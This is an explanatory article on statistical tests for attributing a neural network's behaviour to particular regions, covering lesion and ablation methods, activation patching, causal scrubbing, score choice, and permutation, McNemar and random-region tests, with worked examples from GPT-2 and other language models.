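# Statistical Tests for Attributing a Neural Network's Behaviour to Particular Regions or Hemispheres

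## What it means to say that a behaviour depends on a region

Localisation is the attempt to trace a neural network's behaviour to particular parts of it. A researcher might propose that a language model uses five of its components to continue repeated phrases, or that one half of a two-part vision network is mostly responsible for recognising faces. To test such a claim, researchers usually disable the part and record what the network can no longer do. Almost any damage changes something, so a loss means little until researchers use a statistical test to compare it with the loss that chance, or equal damage elsewhere, would produce.

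### Parts, regions and lesions

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer contains many neurons, which take a weighted sum of their inputs and pass it through a fixed nonlinear function. Training sets the weights, and a neuron's output on a given input is called its activation. Most current language models are transformers, a design that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes in its survey of research on the inner workings of models. Text enters a transformer as tokens (words or pieces of words), and for every token the model keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream. Each layer adds to these numbers twice. First its attention heads, which work in parallel, bring in information from other positions in the text. Then a block of neurons, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms what has accumulated at each position. The residual stream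 at any depth therefore equals the original input plus everything that heads and MLPs have added so far. Removing a head deletes one term from that sum, and the later layers compute from what remains.

A region is any set of these parts that the researcher names in advance: a single neuron, five heads, a whole layer, a cluster of units, or one hemisphere of a network with two parallel halves. The boundary the researcher chooses may not match how functions are divided within the network. As Barez and colleagues explain, single neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader, so damaging one neuron can disturb several behaviours at once.

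A behaviour is what the network does on a stated set of inputs, measured by a stated score. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) likewise defines a task as a dataset and a score. In one of its examples, the model should complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73, and the score compares the probabilities the model gives to later and earlier years. Using different sentences, or a score that counts only the model's top choice, would define a different behaviour, and a region could matter for one but not the other.

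A lesion, which machine-learning papers more often call an ablation, disables a region by replacing its activations or weights and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The lesion effect is the intact network's score minus the lesioned network's score. Suppose a network with two regions, A and B, answers 450 of 500 prompts correctly when intact and 410 when A is lesioned. The lesion effect of A is then 40 prompts, or 8 percentage points (from 90% to 82%).

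### From neurology to artificial networks

The method is much older than artificial neural networks. Pierre Flourens, a French physician, removed parts of animals' brains to test Franz Gall's theory that mental faculties have separate seats there. *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?* recounts that animals without a cerebellum lost coordination and balance, but Flourens lacked instruments for precise lesions, found no specific cognitive deficits, and concluded that cognitive functions are spread throughout the cerebrum. Paul Broca's patient of 1861 was evidence for localisation. The man had lost articulate speech but still understood a good deal, and the autopsy found damage at the back of the left third frontal gyrus. Broca later reported that damage to the matching area on the right did not have this effect. *Affective Prosody and Its Impact on the Neurology of Language*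 notes that nobody sectioned the brain at the time, and that a later CT scan showed the lesion extended beyond the area Broca had described, into the insula, the deep white matter and the striatum.

Neurologists mostly cannot choose the lesions they study. Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018), in *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, write that lesion studies provide causal evidence that brain imaging does not, but they also list problems that weaken this evidence: a patient may have had small strokes or impairments before the injury, lesions follow their own spatial pattern, and the brain adapts to damage.

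Artificial networks avoid most of these problems. The experimenter chooses exactly what to disable, runs the same prompts through the intact and lesioned networks, and can then undo the lesion. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, wrote automatic checks that the lesion zeroes only the chosen head's numbers and that removing it restores the original output exactly. Huang added these checks after finding existing code in which a lesion meant to silence one head actually altered a mixture of all the heads in the layer. A full rerun of the experiments reproduced every saved result byte for byte. An artificial network also doesn't recover between the lesion and the test, because its weights stay fixed unless someone trains it again. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, explicitly adopted the method from neuroscience.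 They retrained damaged networks in a separate experiment and measured how far the networks recovered.

### Five claims and their null hypotheses

Saying that a behaviour "lives in" region A, as someone might after seeing 450 fall to 410, conflates at least five claims. Each needs its own experiment and its own null hypothesis, the statement that a test tries to reject.

| Claim | Experiment | Null hypothesis |
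|---|---|---|
| A carries information about the task | Train a small classifier (a probe) to read the right answer off A's activations | The probe does no better than it would if A's activations had nothing to do with the answer |
| The behaviour depends on A (necessity) | Lesion A | On prompts of this kind, the expected score is the same with and without the lesion |
| The behaviour depends on A more than on comparable regions | Lesion A, and many random regions of the same size from the same layers | A's lesion effect is no larger than that of such a random region |
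| A alone is enough (sufficiency) | Disable everything except A | The score falls short of the intact score by at least a margin stated in advance |
| The behaviour does not depend on B | Lesion B | The lesion lowers the score by at least a margin stated in advance |

A test can support a claim only by rejecting its opposite. To claim sufficiency or non-dependence is to claim that the loss is small, so the null hypothesis in both cases must be that the loss is sizeable.

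Whether a region contains information is a separate question from whether a behaviour depends on that region. A layer can compute something that no later layer uses, and a probe will still find it. Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on language models by deleting a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations and measuring how the predictions changed. They found that high probe accuracy did not mean that the model used the property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) breaks the procedure into four questions: whether the information is present, whether removing it makes the model perform worse, whether removing it does more harm than removing an equal amount of random information, and whether putting it back restores performance. Showing that the information is present does not answer the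 other three. A behaviour can also depend on a region that carries no information about the prompt. If a region outputs the same numbers on every prompt, later layers may still rely on those numbers, and setting them to zero can ruin the behaviour.

Dependence is also a weaker claim than it sounds. The network fails on 40 prompts when A is removed, so A contributes to the behaviour, but it still answers the other 410, so it doesn't need A for most prompts. In this literature, "necessary" usually means that the behaviour gets worse without the region, not that it disappears. A loss of 40 prompts would be ordinary if removing a typical region of A's size lost 38, but unusual if it lost 2.

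Huang's experiment makes that comparison on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads, using prompts that require it to continue a repeated list of words. Huang picked the five heads with the largest lesion effects on one half of the prompts and measured their effects on the other half. Lesioning one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which reduces its probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for randomly drawn heads and 0.051 for heads drawn from the same layers. So the copying behaviour depends on these heads more than on comparable ones. It remains unsettled whether the heads serve copying in particular or whether lesioning them would hurt any task, because a comparison with arithmetic prompts was suggestive at first but weaker in a larger rerun. Huang therefore claims an effect that exceeds the controls and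 declines to say that the heads "compute" the copying.

Necessity and sufficiency are independent of each other, as Chang and Bergen (2025) point out in *Bigram Subnetworks*. A set of components that performs one indispensable step of a computation is necessary but not sufficient. If two sets can each do the whole job, both are sufficient and neither is necessary. Chang and Bergen looked for a region with both properties. In Pythia 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, they found a subnetwork holding 0.17% of the parameters outside the embeddings. With the rest of those parameters set to zero, it closely reproduces bigram predictions, which guess the next word from the current word alone. Ablating such subnetworks in the intact models drastically hurt their predictions, while ablating a random subnetwork of the same size and layout made almost no difference. This is about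 as clean a result as the method yields, but it doesn't show both properties for the same behaviour, because the subnetwork is sufficient for bigram predictions and necessary for the much richer predictions of the whole model.

Neurologists once hoped to find brain areas that were both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, using lesions to test for necessity and brain imaging to test for sufficiency. Genon and colleagues describe how that hope faded once it became clear that different neural systems can produce the same behaviour, which means there may be no area that meets both conditions.

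The 40 prompts lost when region A is removed don't show whether the behaviour also depends on region B. A and B may carry out successive steps of one computation, both of them necessary. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) makes the general point about its own test on attention heads, where rejecting the null does not establish that the set of heads is as small as it could be or that it is the only such set.

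### Chance, and a shuffle small enough to do by hand

The lesioned network will give 410 correct answers each time it is run on the same 500 prompts, so the loss of 40 needs no test as a statement about those prompts. Chance matters when the researcher generalises from a sample, either from these 500 prompts to all prompts of that kind, or from this region to all the regions that someone might have lesioned.

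A test compares one number computed from the results, the test statistic, with the values it would take if the null hypothesis were true. Those values make up the reference distribution. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. It differs from the effect size, which is how much the lesion reduces performance (here by 40 prompts, or 8 percentage points). With half a million prompts, a loss of a tenth of a percentage point could have a tiny p-value and still be too small to matter.

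Reshuffling the data can often supply a reference distribution when no formula does. According to *How do my distributions differ?*, R. A. Fisher introduced the idea in the 1930s and E. J. G. Pitman worked out the theory in 1937 and 1938. A permutation test assumes that if the null hypothesis is true, certain labels are interchangeable, so every way of assigning them is equally likely.

Suppose a layer has five attention heads, and a researcher has named heads 1 and 2 as the region before measuring anything. Lesioned one at a time, the five heads cost 9, 6, 7, 2 and 1 correct answers. The region's total is 9 + 6 = 15. The null hypothesis is that membership of the region has nothing to do with how much a head matters, so the label "in the region" could have fallen on any two of the five. There are ten such pairs, and their totals are:

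| Pair | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 | 1, 5 | 2, 3 | 2, 4 | 2, 5 | 3, 4 | 3, 5 | 4, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 15 | 16 | 11 | 10 | 13 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 3 |

Two of the ten totals, including the observed one, are 15 or more, so p = 2/10 = 0.2. A random pair of heads would do at least as well one time in five, even though the effect averages 7.5 lost answers per head inside the region against 3.3 outside. The smallest possible p-value in this layer is 0.1, because the observed pair is always included in the count. A layer of twelve heads with a region of three allows 220 choices, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.005.

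Real cases have too many arrangements to list. Five heads out of GPT-2 small's 144 can be chosen in some 481 million ways, so Huang drew 1,000 sets at random. If k of B random draws match or beat the observed value, then

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1).

None of the 1,000 did, so the p-value is 1/1001, or about 0.001. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains that the added 1s ensure that a researcher who rejects whenever p is at most 0.05 will reject a true null hypothesis no more than 5% of the time. Without them, the formula could return a p-value of zero, which no finite number of draws can justify.

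The null hypothesis determines which labels to shuffle. Randomly reassigning the label "in the region" among heads tests whether the region matters more than comparable regions. Randomly swapping the labels "intact" and "lesioned" within each prompt tests whether a lesion has any effect.

### When the test finds nothing

Five heads are too few to tell whether heads 1 and 2 are ordinary, so the p-value of 0.2 above doesn't prove that they are. By convention, researchers call a p-value above 0.05 "not significant". In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, a note for medical readers, Altman and Bland (1995) considered misreading non-significant findings a far greater problem than overrating significant ones.

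Suppose that lesioning region A turns 40 of the 500 answers from right to wrong and changes no others, and that a researcher tests only ten of the prompts, drawn at random. The chance that the draw misses all 40 affected prompts is about 0.92^10, or 43%. In that case, the researcher would see no change and might wrongly report that the behaviour does not depend on A. Ten unchanged answers do make large losses implausible, because if the lesion spoiled more than 26% of answers, such a result would occur less than 5% of the time. But the result is still compatible with any loss from zero to 26%, including the true 8%.

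Altman and Bland (2004), in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, found the same error in a published trial. Its investigators concluded that removing children's adenoids does not prevent further ear infections, even though their 95% confidence interval included an absolute risk reduction of 18%.

A large p-value after lesioning B is therefore not enough to show that the behaviour does not depend on B. The researcher has to run an equivalence test, which means stating beforehand how small a loss would count as negligible, then collecting enough prompts to reject the hypothesis that the lesion causes a loss at least that large.

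## Ways of disabling a region, and what each one measures

The size of a loss, and sometimes whether a loss appears at all, depends on how the researcher disables the region. Later layers need input from every neuron and head, so a lesion has to replace the region's activation with some other value. The common methods differ in what they substitute for a(x), the region's activation on prompt x.

| Lesion | Value in place of a(x) | What a drop in the score indicates |
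|---|---|---|
| Zeroing activations | 0 | Later layers rely on the region's output, whether or not that output varies between prompts |
| Zeroing weights | The region's output after some or all of its weights become 0 | The computation those weights perform contributes to the behaviour |
| Mean replacement | μ, the average of a(X) over a set of prompts | Later layers rely on how the output varies between prompts |
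| Resampling | a(X′), with X′ another prompt drawn at random | Later layers rely on the output belonging to this prompt |
| Activation patching | a(x′), with x′ a chosen counterpart of x | The region responds to the difference between x and x′, and later layers use that response |
| Optimal ablation | a*, the constant that does the least damage | The region supplies information about the prompt that no constant can replace |

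These readings hold only if the substituted value does no harm of its own, and often it does.

### A neuron that always outputs 5

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads that emerge during the later training of reasoning models, writes an activation as a(x) = μ + δ(x), its mean plus its deviation from that mean. Zeroing the activation removes both terms, while replacing it with its mean removes only δ(x).

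Suppose a neuron outputs 5 on every prompt, so μ = 5 and δ(x) = 0. The next unit computes u = max(0, n + s − 5), where n is this neuron's output and s is a signal from elsewhere in the network, equal to 2 when the right answer is "yes" and 0 when it is "no". The network answers "yes" if u is above 1. With n = 5, u is 2 or 0, and every answer is right. Setting n to 0 makes n + s − 5 equal to −3 or −5, so u is always 0 and the network always answers "no". If half of the right answers are "yes", accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Replacing n with its mean leaves it at 5, so accuracy stays at 100%.

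Both results are correct. The next unit depends on receiving a 5, and the neuron carries no information about the answer. The signal s separates "yes" from "no", and it would be a mistake to conclude from the zeroing result that the neuron helps. Zeroing n pushed the next unit into a range it never reaches in normal use, where s no longer has any effect. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for an activation.

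The choice between zeros and means matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) lesioned the 1% of units most involved in various grammatical judgements, once with zeros and once with means, and correlated the resulting losses. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 for the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose average activations are close to zero. It was 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2, whose averages often differ significantly from zero. Researchers developed many of their methods on GPT-2, so the choice matters more in that literature than it might in work on another model. It made little difference for attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. When *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) disabled the five heads that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics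 problems, performance dropped by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means.

Mean replacement has its own weaknesses. In early trials for *Thinking Sparks!*, it barely distinguished one group of heads from another, so the study used only zeroing and treated a large loss only as evidence of necessity under complete removal. That interpretation is fair, but early results guided the choice of lesion. The mean can also be a value that later layers have never received, such as 5 for a neuron that outputs 0 on half the prompts and 10 on the other half.

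Zeroing can also remove different things in different architectures. Zeroing everything a transformer layer adds to the residual stream is the same as skipping the layer. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) skipped whole layers in a Qwen model, which removed each layer's feed-forward block along with the part under study. In a Falcon model, where two components run side by side within a layer, it could zero one and leave the other running. The study therefore warns against comparing the sizes of the two models' losses and relies on comparisons within each model.

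### Zeroing weights

A neuron computes f(w·x + b), where w holds its incoming weights and b is a constant. Zeroing its outgoing weights has the same effect as zeroing its activation, but zeroing w leaves an output of f(b), which may not be zero. The difference is greater for attention heads. A head's attention depends on comparing a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier one. Zeroing the weights that produce the keys gives all positions the same score, so the head averages over everything it can attend to instead of outputting zero.

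Weights usually scatter around zero, so zero is a typical value for a weight. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compared zeros with averages as replacements for 75% or 100% of the weights in selected components of Gemma-3-1B. Using the average of the whole weight matrix caused nearly the same damage as using zeros, with a typical difference of about 2% in how far the model's predictions moved. Row or column averages made the generated text more variable.

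Some researchers add random noise to weights instead of deleting them. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) matched a damaged model's naming errors to those of people with aphasia, and found that the choice of units within a layer hardly mattered when adding noise. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 5.3%, compared with 23.6% for zeroing. Two random regions of equal size can therefore give quite different losses under zeroing, so a researcher needs to test many regions to learn the typical effect.

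### Borrowing activations from another prompt

Resampling replaces a region's activation with one the region produces for a different prompt, so the neuron that outputs 0 or 10 sends on a 0 or a 10 and never a 5. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* also argues for resampling because it fits what people mean when they say that a module doesn't matter. They mean that its activations carry no information relevant to the behaviour, not that the activations are unused, which would imply that replacing them with enormous numbers changes nothing. Resampling keeps the activations' usual distribution and breaks only their link to the current prompt. The combination can still be unfamiliar to the network, because the region's activation comes from one prompt and everything around it from another.

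Activation patching replaces a region's activations with those from another prompt, which the experimenter chooses. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example "The Colosseum is in". Inserting activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, and inserting them from an Italian version of the sentence shows where it stores the language. Patching cannot detect regions that the change of prompt does not affect. If the two prompts ask which country Angela Merkel and Joe Biden lead, for example, patching will not find whatever establishes that the answer is a country.

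The direction of the patch also matters. Noising puts activations from the altered prompt into a run on the original and shows which regions are necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts original activations into a run on the altered prompt and shows which regions are enough to restore it. Suppose component C responds only when A and B both do. Noising A alone breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone restores nothing, because B is still wrong. If instead either A or B is enough for C, noising A changes nothing, because B still works, while denoising A restores the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that the two experiments are not symmetric. The lesions in the table all resemble noising, so they can miss a region that has a backup. Where no suitable second prompt exists, *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, uses zeroing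 instead and warns that zeroing takes the network off its normal distribution.

Altering a prompt can also disturb more than the information it is meant to remove. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared replacing key words with similar words to adding random (Gaussian) noise to the numbers that encode them. It used a standard test called indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 small has to continue "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". A few heads copy the name, and on ordinary prompts they place 0.58 of their attention on it. When a name is swapped, the pattern stays intact and the heads attend to the other person instead. Under noise they split their attention, 0.26 to Mary and 0.21 to John, so the noise disturbed the mechanism that uses the information as well as removing the information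 itself.

Whether researchers add noise or replace words changes what they find. In an experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak in the middle layers two to five times higher than word replacement did. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words wherever possible, though they don't call the higher peak an illusion.

### The constant that does least damage

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which a lesion can hurt. Deletion removes information about the prompt that later layers would have used. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the network treats the prompt as a different one or enters a state it never reached in training. Only deletion reflects what the region contributed. To keep spoofing small, they hold the region at the constant

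a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(X; a), M(X))],

where M(X) is the intact network's output, M(X; a) is its output with the region fixed at a, and L measures the discrepancy between the two. No other lesion that ignores the prompt can do less damage by this measure. A random replacement does as much damage, on average, as the constants it might happen to take, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member. Zeroing, mean replacement and resampling all delete the same information, so whatever damage they do beyond that of a* comes from spoofing.

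On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation of the median component did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean replacement. So for a typical component, nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing did not come from lost information. The methods also ranked components differently. Li and Janson used patching with altered names as the reference, and its ranking correlated at 0.907 with that of optimal ablation but only at 0.590 with that of zeroing. A researcher who picks the top five heads by zeroing may be picking those whose zeroed output most disrupts the model, rather than those that carry the most information for the task.

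These figures come from one task in a small model, and the method can still cause spoofing, since every available constant may convey something false. It also takes more computation, because Li and Janson find the constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean, and a large region requires fitting many numbers. Fitting and measuring on the same few prompts would make the damage look smaller than it is, so the measurement requires separate prompts.

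### Causal scrubbing

Resampling can test a single region or a whole account of how a network works. In causal scrubbing, the researcher first writes the hypothesis as a diagram of what each important part of the network computes. Redwood Research illustrates this with a network that takes three numbers and decides whether the first or the second exceeds 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two results, and part C is irrelevant.

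The algorithm then makes every swap that this hypothesis permits. On the input (5, 6, 7), A's activation may come from a run on (8, 0, 4), because the first number exceeds 3 in both. C's activation may come from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output. For each important part, it draws a random input that agrees with the current one on what that part supposedly computes. It draws a random input for everything else, then repeats the process for the parts further upstream. If the hypothesis is right, the average score after these swaps should match that of the intact network.

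The claim that a behaviour depends on region A alone is a simple hypothesis of this kind, because it lets the experimenter resample everything outside A. Passing the test doesn't prove the claim. Redwood Research notes that the procedure checks only whether a part of the network treats inputs as equivalent when they are equivalent under the hypothesis, so some wrong hypotheses will pass. The test also compares averages, so swaps that help some prompts and harm others can cancel out.

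### Choosing the score

The last layer of a language model gives each possible next token a number, its logit. The model converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Researchers mostly use four scores computed from these numbers.

| Score | Definition |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The share of prompts on which the right token has the highest logit |
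| Logit difference | logit(right token) − logit(a chosen wrong token) |
| Log probability | ln p(right token) |
| KL divergence | The sum over all tokens t of p(t) ln[p(t)/q(t)], with p from the intact network and q from the lesioned one |

Accuracy is a thresholded score that changes only when the right token falls behind a rival, so it can hide a large effect and exaggerate a small one. A lesion that removes 2.9 from the logit difference spoils no answers on easy prompts where the difference is 3, while a lesion that removes only 0.4 spoils every answer on hard prompts where the difference is 0.3. Heimersheim and Nanda add that when many components contribute, accuracy can attribute the whole effect to whichever one happens to move the answer past the threshold. They accept accuracy for confirming a finished hypothesis, where the right answer is what matters, but not for searching.

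Probabilities have no threshold but distort in a similar way. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Probabilities also cannot fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda looked for heads that should lower the probability of the right answer when patched into a run on an altered prompt. That probability was already 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. Their cut-off for detecting a head, two standard deviations from the mean, was −0.027. Head 10 in layer 11, one of two heads known to hurt the model's performance on this task, scored −0.022 and was missed, although it was detected when they measured the logit difference.

 

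The logit difference ignores anything that raises or lowers the logits of the right and wrong tokens equally, which usefully excludes heads that promote names in general. But it can improve just because the wrong token's logit fell. When a run on an altered prompt strongly favours the wrong token, a patch that does indiscriminate damage to the network lowers that token's logit, which looks like a recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several scores and trusting the logit difference most where they disagree.

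KL divergence measures how much the predictions change, whether they get better or worse, so it suits cases with no fixed right answer. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) used it to test a group of six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Zeroing the six on prompts ending in "an" gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while zeroing six random neurons left most predictions almost unchanged. Because KL divergence can't be negative, even a harmless lesion scores slightly above zero, and zeroing random neurons provides a baseline for that score.

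### Lesion curves

A lesion curve plots the network's score against the share of units removed. The researcher orders the units, at random or by estimated importance, and removes them a few at a time, measuring the score after each step, until none are left. A steep early drop suggests that the score depends mostly on a few units. A flat start followed by a collapse suggests redundancy. Shilov and colleagues found the second pattern in their six neurons, which they describe as casting redundant votes. Removing any one did almost no damage, but removing several together disrupted the prediction.

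The score alone can produce the same shape, even when no neuron compensates for the loss of another. Suppose six neurons each add 1 to the logit difference and the rest of the network subtracts 2.5. The intact difference is 3.5, and each removal lowers it by exactly 1. Accuracy stays at 100% through three removals, then falls to 0 at the fourth. If there are only two possible answers, the KL divergence is 0.02 after one removal and 2.37 after six, about 120 times as much. Plotting the logit difference as well would show a straight line.

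Researchers often compare ways of ranking units by the area under each one's curve, but which method does best can depend on the lesion. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) found that gradient-based rankings that did well when the lesion inserted activations from another prompt did much worse when it set activations to zero.

### Estimating lesions from gradients

Patching every head of Llama-3.1-8B one at a time takes 1,024 separate interventions per prompt, and patching every neuron takes far more. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from a single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how the output responds to small changes inside the network. If patching would change a region's activation from a to a + δ, the true effect on a score M is M(a + δ) − M(a), and the estimate is

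estimated effect = ∇M(a) · δ,

the slope of the score at a multiplied by the size of the change. This is exact if the score responds in a straight line. In the earlier example, on a "yes" prompt, u rises by 1 for each unit of n, so the estimate for zeroing n is a fall of 5. The true fall is 2, because u stops at 0.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced the error to the curvature of the whole downstream network. For smooth functions, the error equals ½ δᵀHδ plus a smaller remainder, where the matrix H describes how the slope changes as the activation moves. Earlier corrections had used the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the downstream network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger and almost uncorrelated with the neuron's (r = 0.04), and that correcting with the neuron's curvature gave errors above 750%, worse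 than no correction. Their method computes the ½ δᵀHδ term for the full network with one extra backward pass.

In GPT-2 small, head 11 in layer 4 detects repeated names in the Mary-and-John task. Its effect measured by actual patching is 0.765, the seventh largest of the model's 144 heads. Attribution patching gave an estimate of 0.174, too low by a factor of 4.4, which ranked the head 27th, low enough to be left off a short list of important heads. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404, just over half the measured effect, and the rank to 12th.

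The correction reduced median errors from about 4% to 7% to about 1% or less for attention heads, and from around 33% to 35% to 12% to 16% for neurons measured before their nonlinear function. It can overshoot when the patch is large. On the same naming task in Pythia-410M, it raised the error on the five most important heads from 22% to 47%, and Zhang and Wang had to split the patch into five smaller steps to bring it down to 18%. On factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, even five steps reduced the error only from 53% to 49%.

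They also propose a warning score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. It is 1.32 for the head in layer 4, above their threshold of 0.3. In Pythia-410M, using that threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. Gradients can therefore narrow down where to look, but a researcher who wants a p-value for a particular head should lesion it directly.

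## Comparing a lesion with the intact network and with random regions

Lesioning region A causes a net loss of 40 of the network's 450 correct answers. A prompt-by-prompt comparison with the intact network may show that this loss is unlikely to be due to chance. Lesioning random regions can still cause similar losses, because a network may depend a little on almost every part of itself.

### The paired test

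Suppose the lesion turns 60 answers from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. The 500 prompts then divide like this:

| | Right when lesioned | Wrong when lesioned |
|---|---|---|
| Right when intact | 390 | 60 |
| Wrong when intact | 20 | 30 |

McNemar's test uses only the 80 prompts whose outcome changed. If the lesion makes no difference to expected accuracy, each of those 80 is as likely to have improved as to have got worse, so the split should look like 80 tosses of a fair coin. A split at least as uneven as 60 to 20, in either direction, has a probability of about 0.000009. For large counts there is a shortcut:

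(60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 20.

The researcher compares this number with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, where values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. The loss is clearly real, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.6 to 11.4 percentage points.

The p-value depends on how many answers the lesion spoiled and how many it repaired, not just on the net loss. If it had spoiled 40 answers and repaired none, p would be about two in a trillion. If it had spoiled 90 and repaired all 50 of the intact network's errors, the net loss would be the same, but p would be about 0.001. Ignoring the pairing and treating the two runs as separate samples of 500 prompts would give about 0.0003, about thirty times the correct value, because it treats the varying difficulty of the prompts as noise even though both networks answered the same ones.

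Sign-flipping extends the idea to scores that aren't simply right or wrong, such as the logit difference. Suppose a lesion lowers the logit difference on four prompts by 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and raises it by 0.1 on a fifth, for a total drop of 2.0. If the labels "intact" and "lesioned" were interchangeable within each prompt, each change was equally likely to have had the opposite sign, which gives 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns. Only the observed pattern and the one in which all five scores fall give a total drop of at least 2.0. So p = 2/32 = 0.0625, or 0.125 counting both directions. With hundreds of prompts, a computer samples sign patterns at random instead of listing them all. McNemar's test is the special case in which every difference is 1, 0 or −1.

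For continuous scores, sign-flipping assumes that the differences between lesioned and intact scores are symmetric around zero, which is a slightly stronger assumption than equal averages. A lesion that slightly improves scores on most prompts and greatly lowers them on a few may leave the average unchanged but make the differences asymmetric. With few prompts, the test may then reject too often.

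In a sign-flip test, the researcher flips one sign per independent unit, and the choice of unit can change whether the result is significant. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* zeroed one weight matrix at a time in five models of about a billion parameters, then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to mark the replies for 21 symptoms of aphasia, such as repetition and missing function words. It compared attention lesions with lesions to the feed-forward blocks (MLPs). The average symptom rates after the two kinds of lesion differed by 3.73 percentage points, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences. Flipping one sign for each of 360 combinations of model, layer and severity gave p = 0.0004. Averaging within each of the five models first gave p = 0.091, and averaging within each of the three model families gave p = 0.333.

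Neither of those larger p-values could have been significant. With three families there are only eight sign patterns, and flipping all three signs leaves the distance unchanged, so at least two of the eight always match the observed value and p can't go below 0.25. With five models the limit is 2/32, or 0.0625. The evidence for a difference is therefore good for these models and layers but weak for language models in general. The difference is also small. A classifier trained on the other models' results could tell an attention lesion from a feed-forward one with a balanced accuracy of only 55.3%, where guessing gives 50%.

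### The random-region test

A p-value of 0.000009 leaves little doubt that the behaviour depends on A. To test whether A matters more than comparable regions, the researcher lesions B of them, chosen at random, and scores the network on the same 500 prompts after each lesion. The p-value is again (k + 1) / (B + 1), where k is now the number of random regions whose lesions do at least as much damage as lesioning A.

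Suppose that lesioning any one of 120 of the 999 random regions loses 40 or more correct answers. Then p = 121/1000 = 0.121. Lesioning about one random region in eight does at least as much damage as lesioning A, so the behaviour depends on A, but no more than on many other regions.

With 5,000 prompts and the same proportions, the paired p-value would shrink to almost zero, but the random-region p-value would stay near 0.12. The random-region p-value estimates A's rank among regions of its kind, which is a property of the network. Lesioning 999 regions estimates that rank to within about two percentage points, and lesioning more would make the estimate more precise without changing the rank itself.

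The tests can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose that lesioning A makes three correct answers wrong and corrects none, while lesioning each of 999 random regions lowers the number of correct answers by at most two. The random-region test gives p = 0.001, but the paired test gives p = 0.25, because three fair coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. Lesioning A does the most damage on these 500 prompts but might not on another 500.

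A rank also leaves out the size of the gap, since a region can rank first among a thousand by a wide margin or by a single prompt. If lesions to random regions lose 25 correct answers on average, the lesion to A does 1.6 times the typical damage, and a researcher should report that ratio alongside the p-value.

The smallest possible p-value depends on the number of random regions. It is 0.25 with three regions, 0.05 with 19, 0.01 with 99 and 0.001 with 999. Using few random regions also makes the p-value vary more between repeats of the test. If 4% of all comparable regions do as much damage as A, a test with 99 random regions will still give a p-value above 0.05 more than a third of the time.

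### What to match

Any systematic difference between A and the random regions could also explain A's larger effect. The most obvious is size, since removing 50 neurons usually does more harm than removing five.

A region's layer can matter just as much. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* added noise to one layer at a time of LLaVA 1.6, a model that takes images as well as text, and had it name pictures. Across the noise settings, accuracy averaged 20.2% when the noise was in the first of the 40 layers and 71.9% when it was in the last. So any region in an early layer would seem unusually important compared with random regions drawn from the whole network. Huang's comparison in GPT-2 small is consistent with this, since heads from the same layers had larger effects than heads drawn from anywhere.

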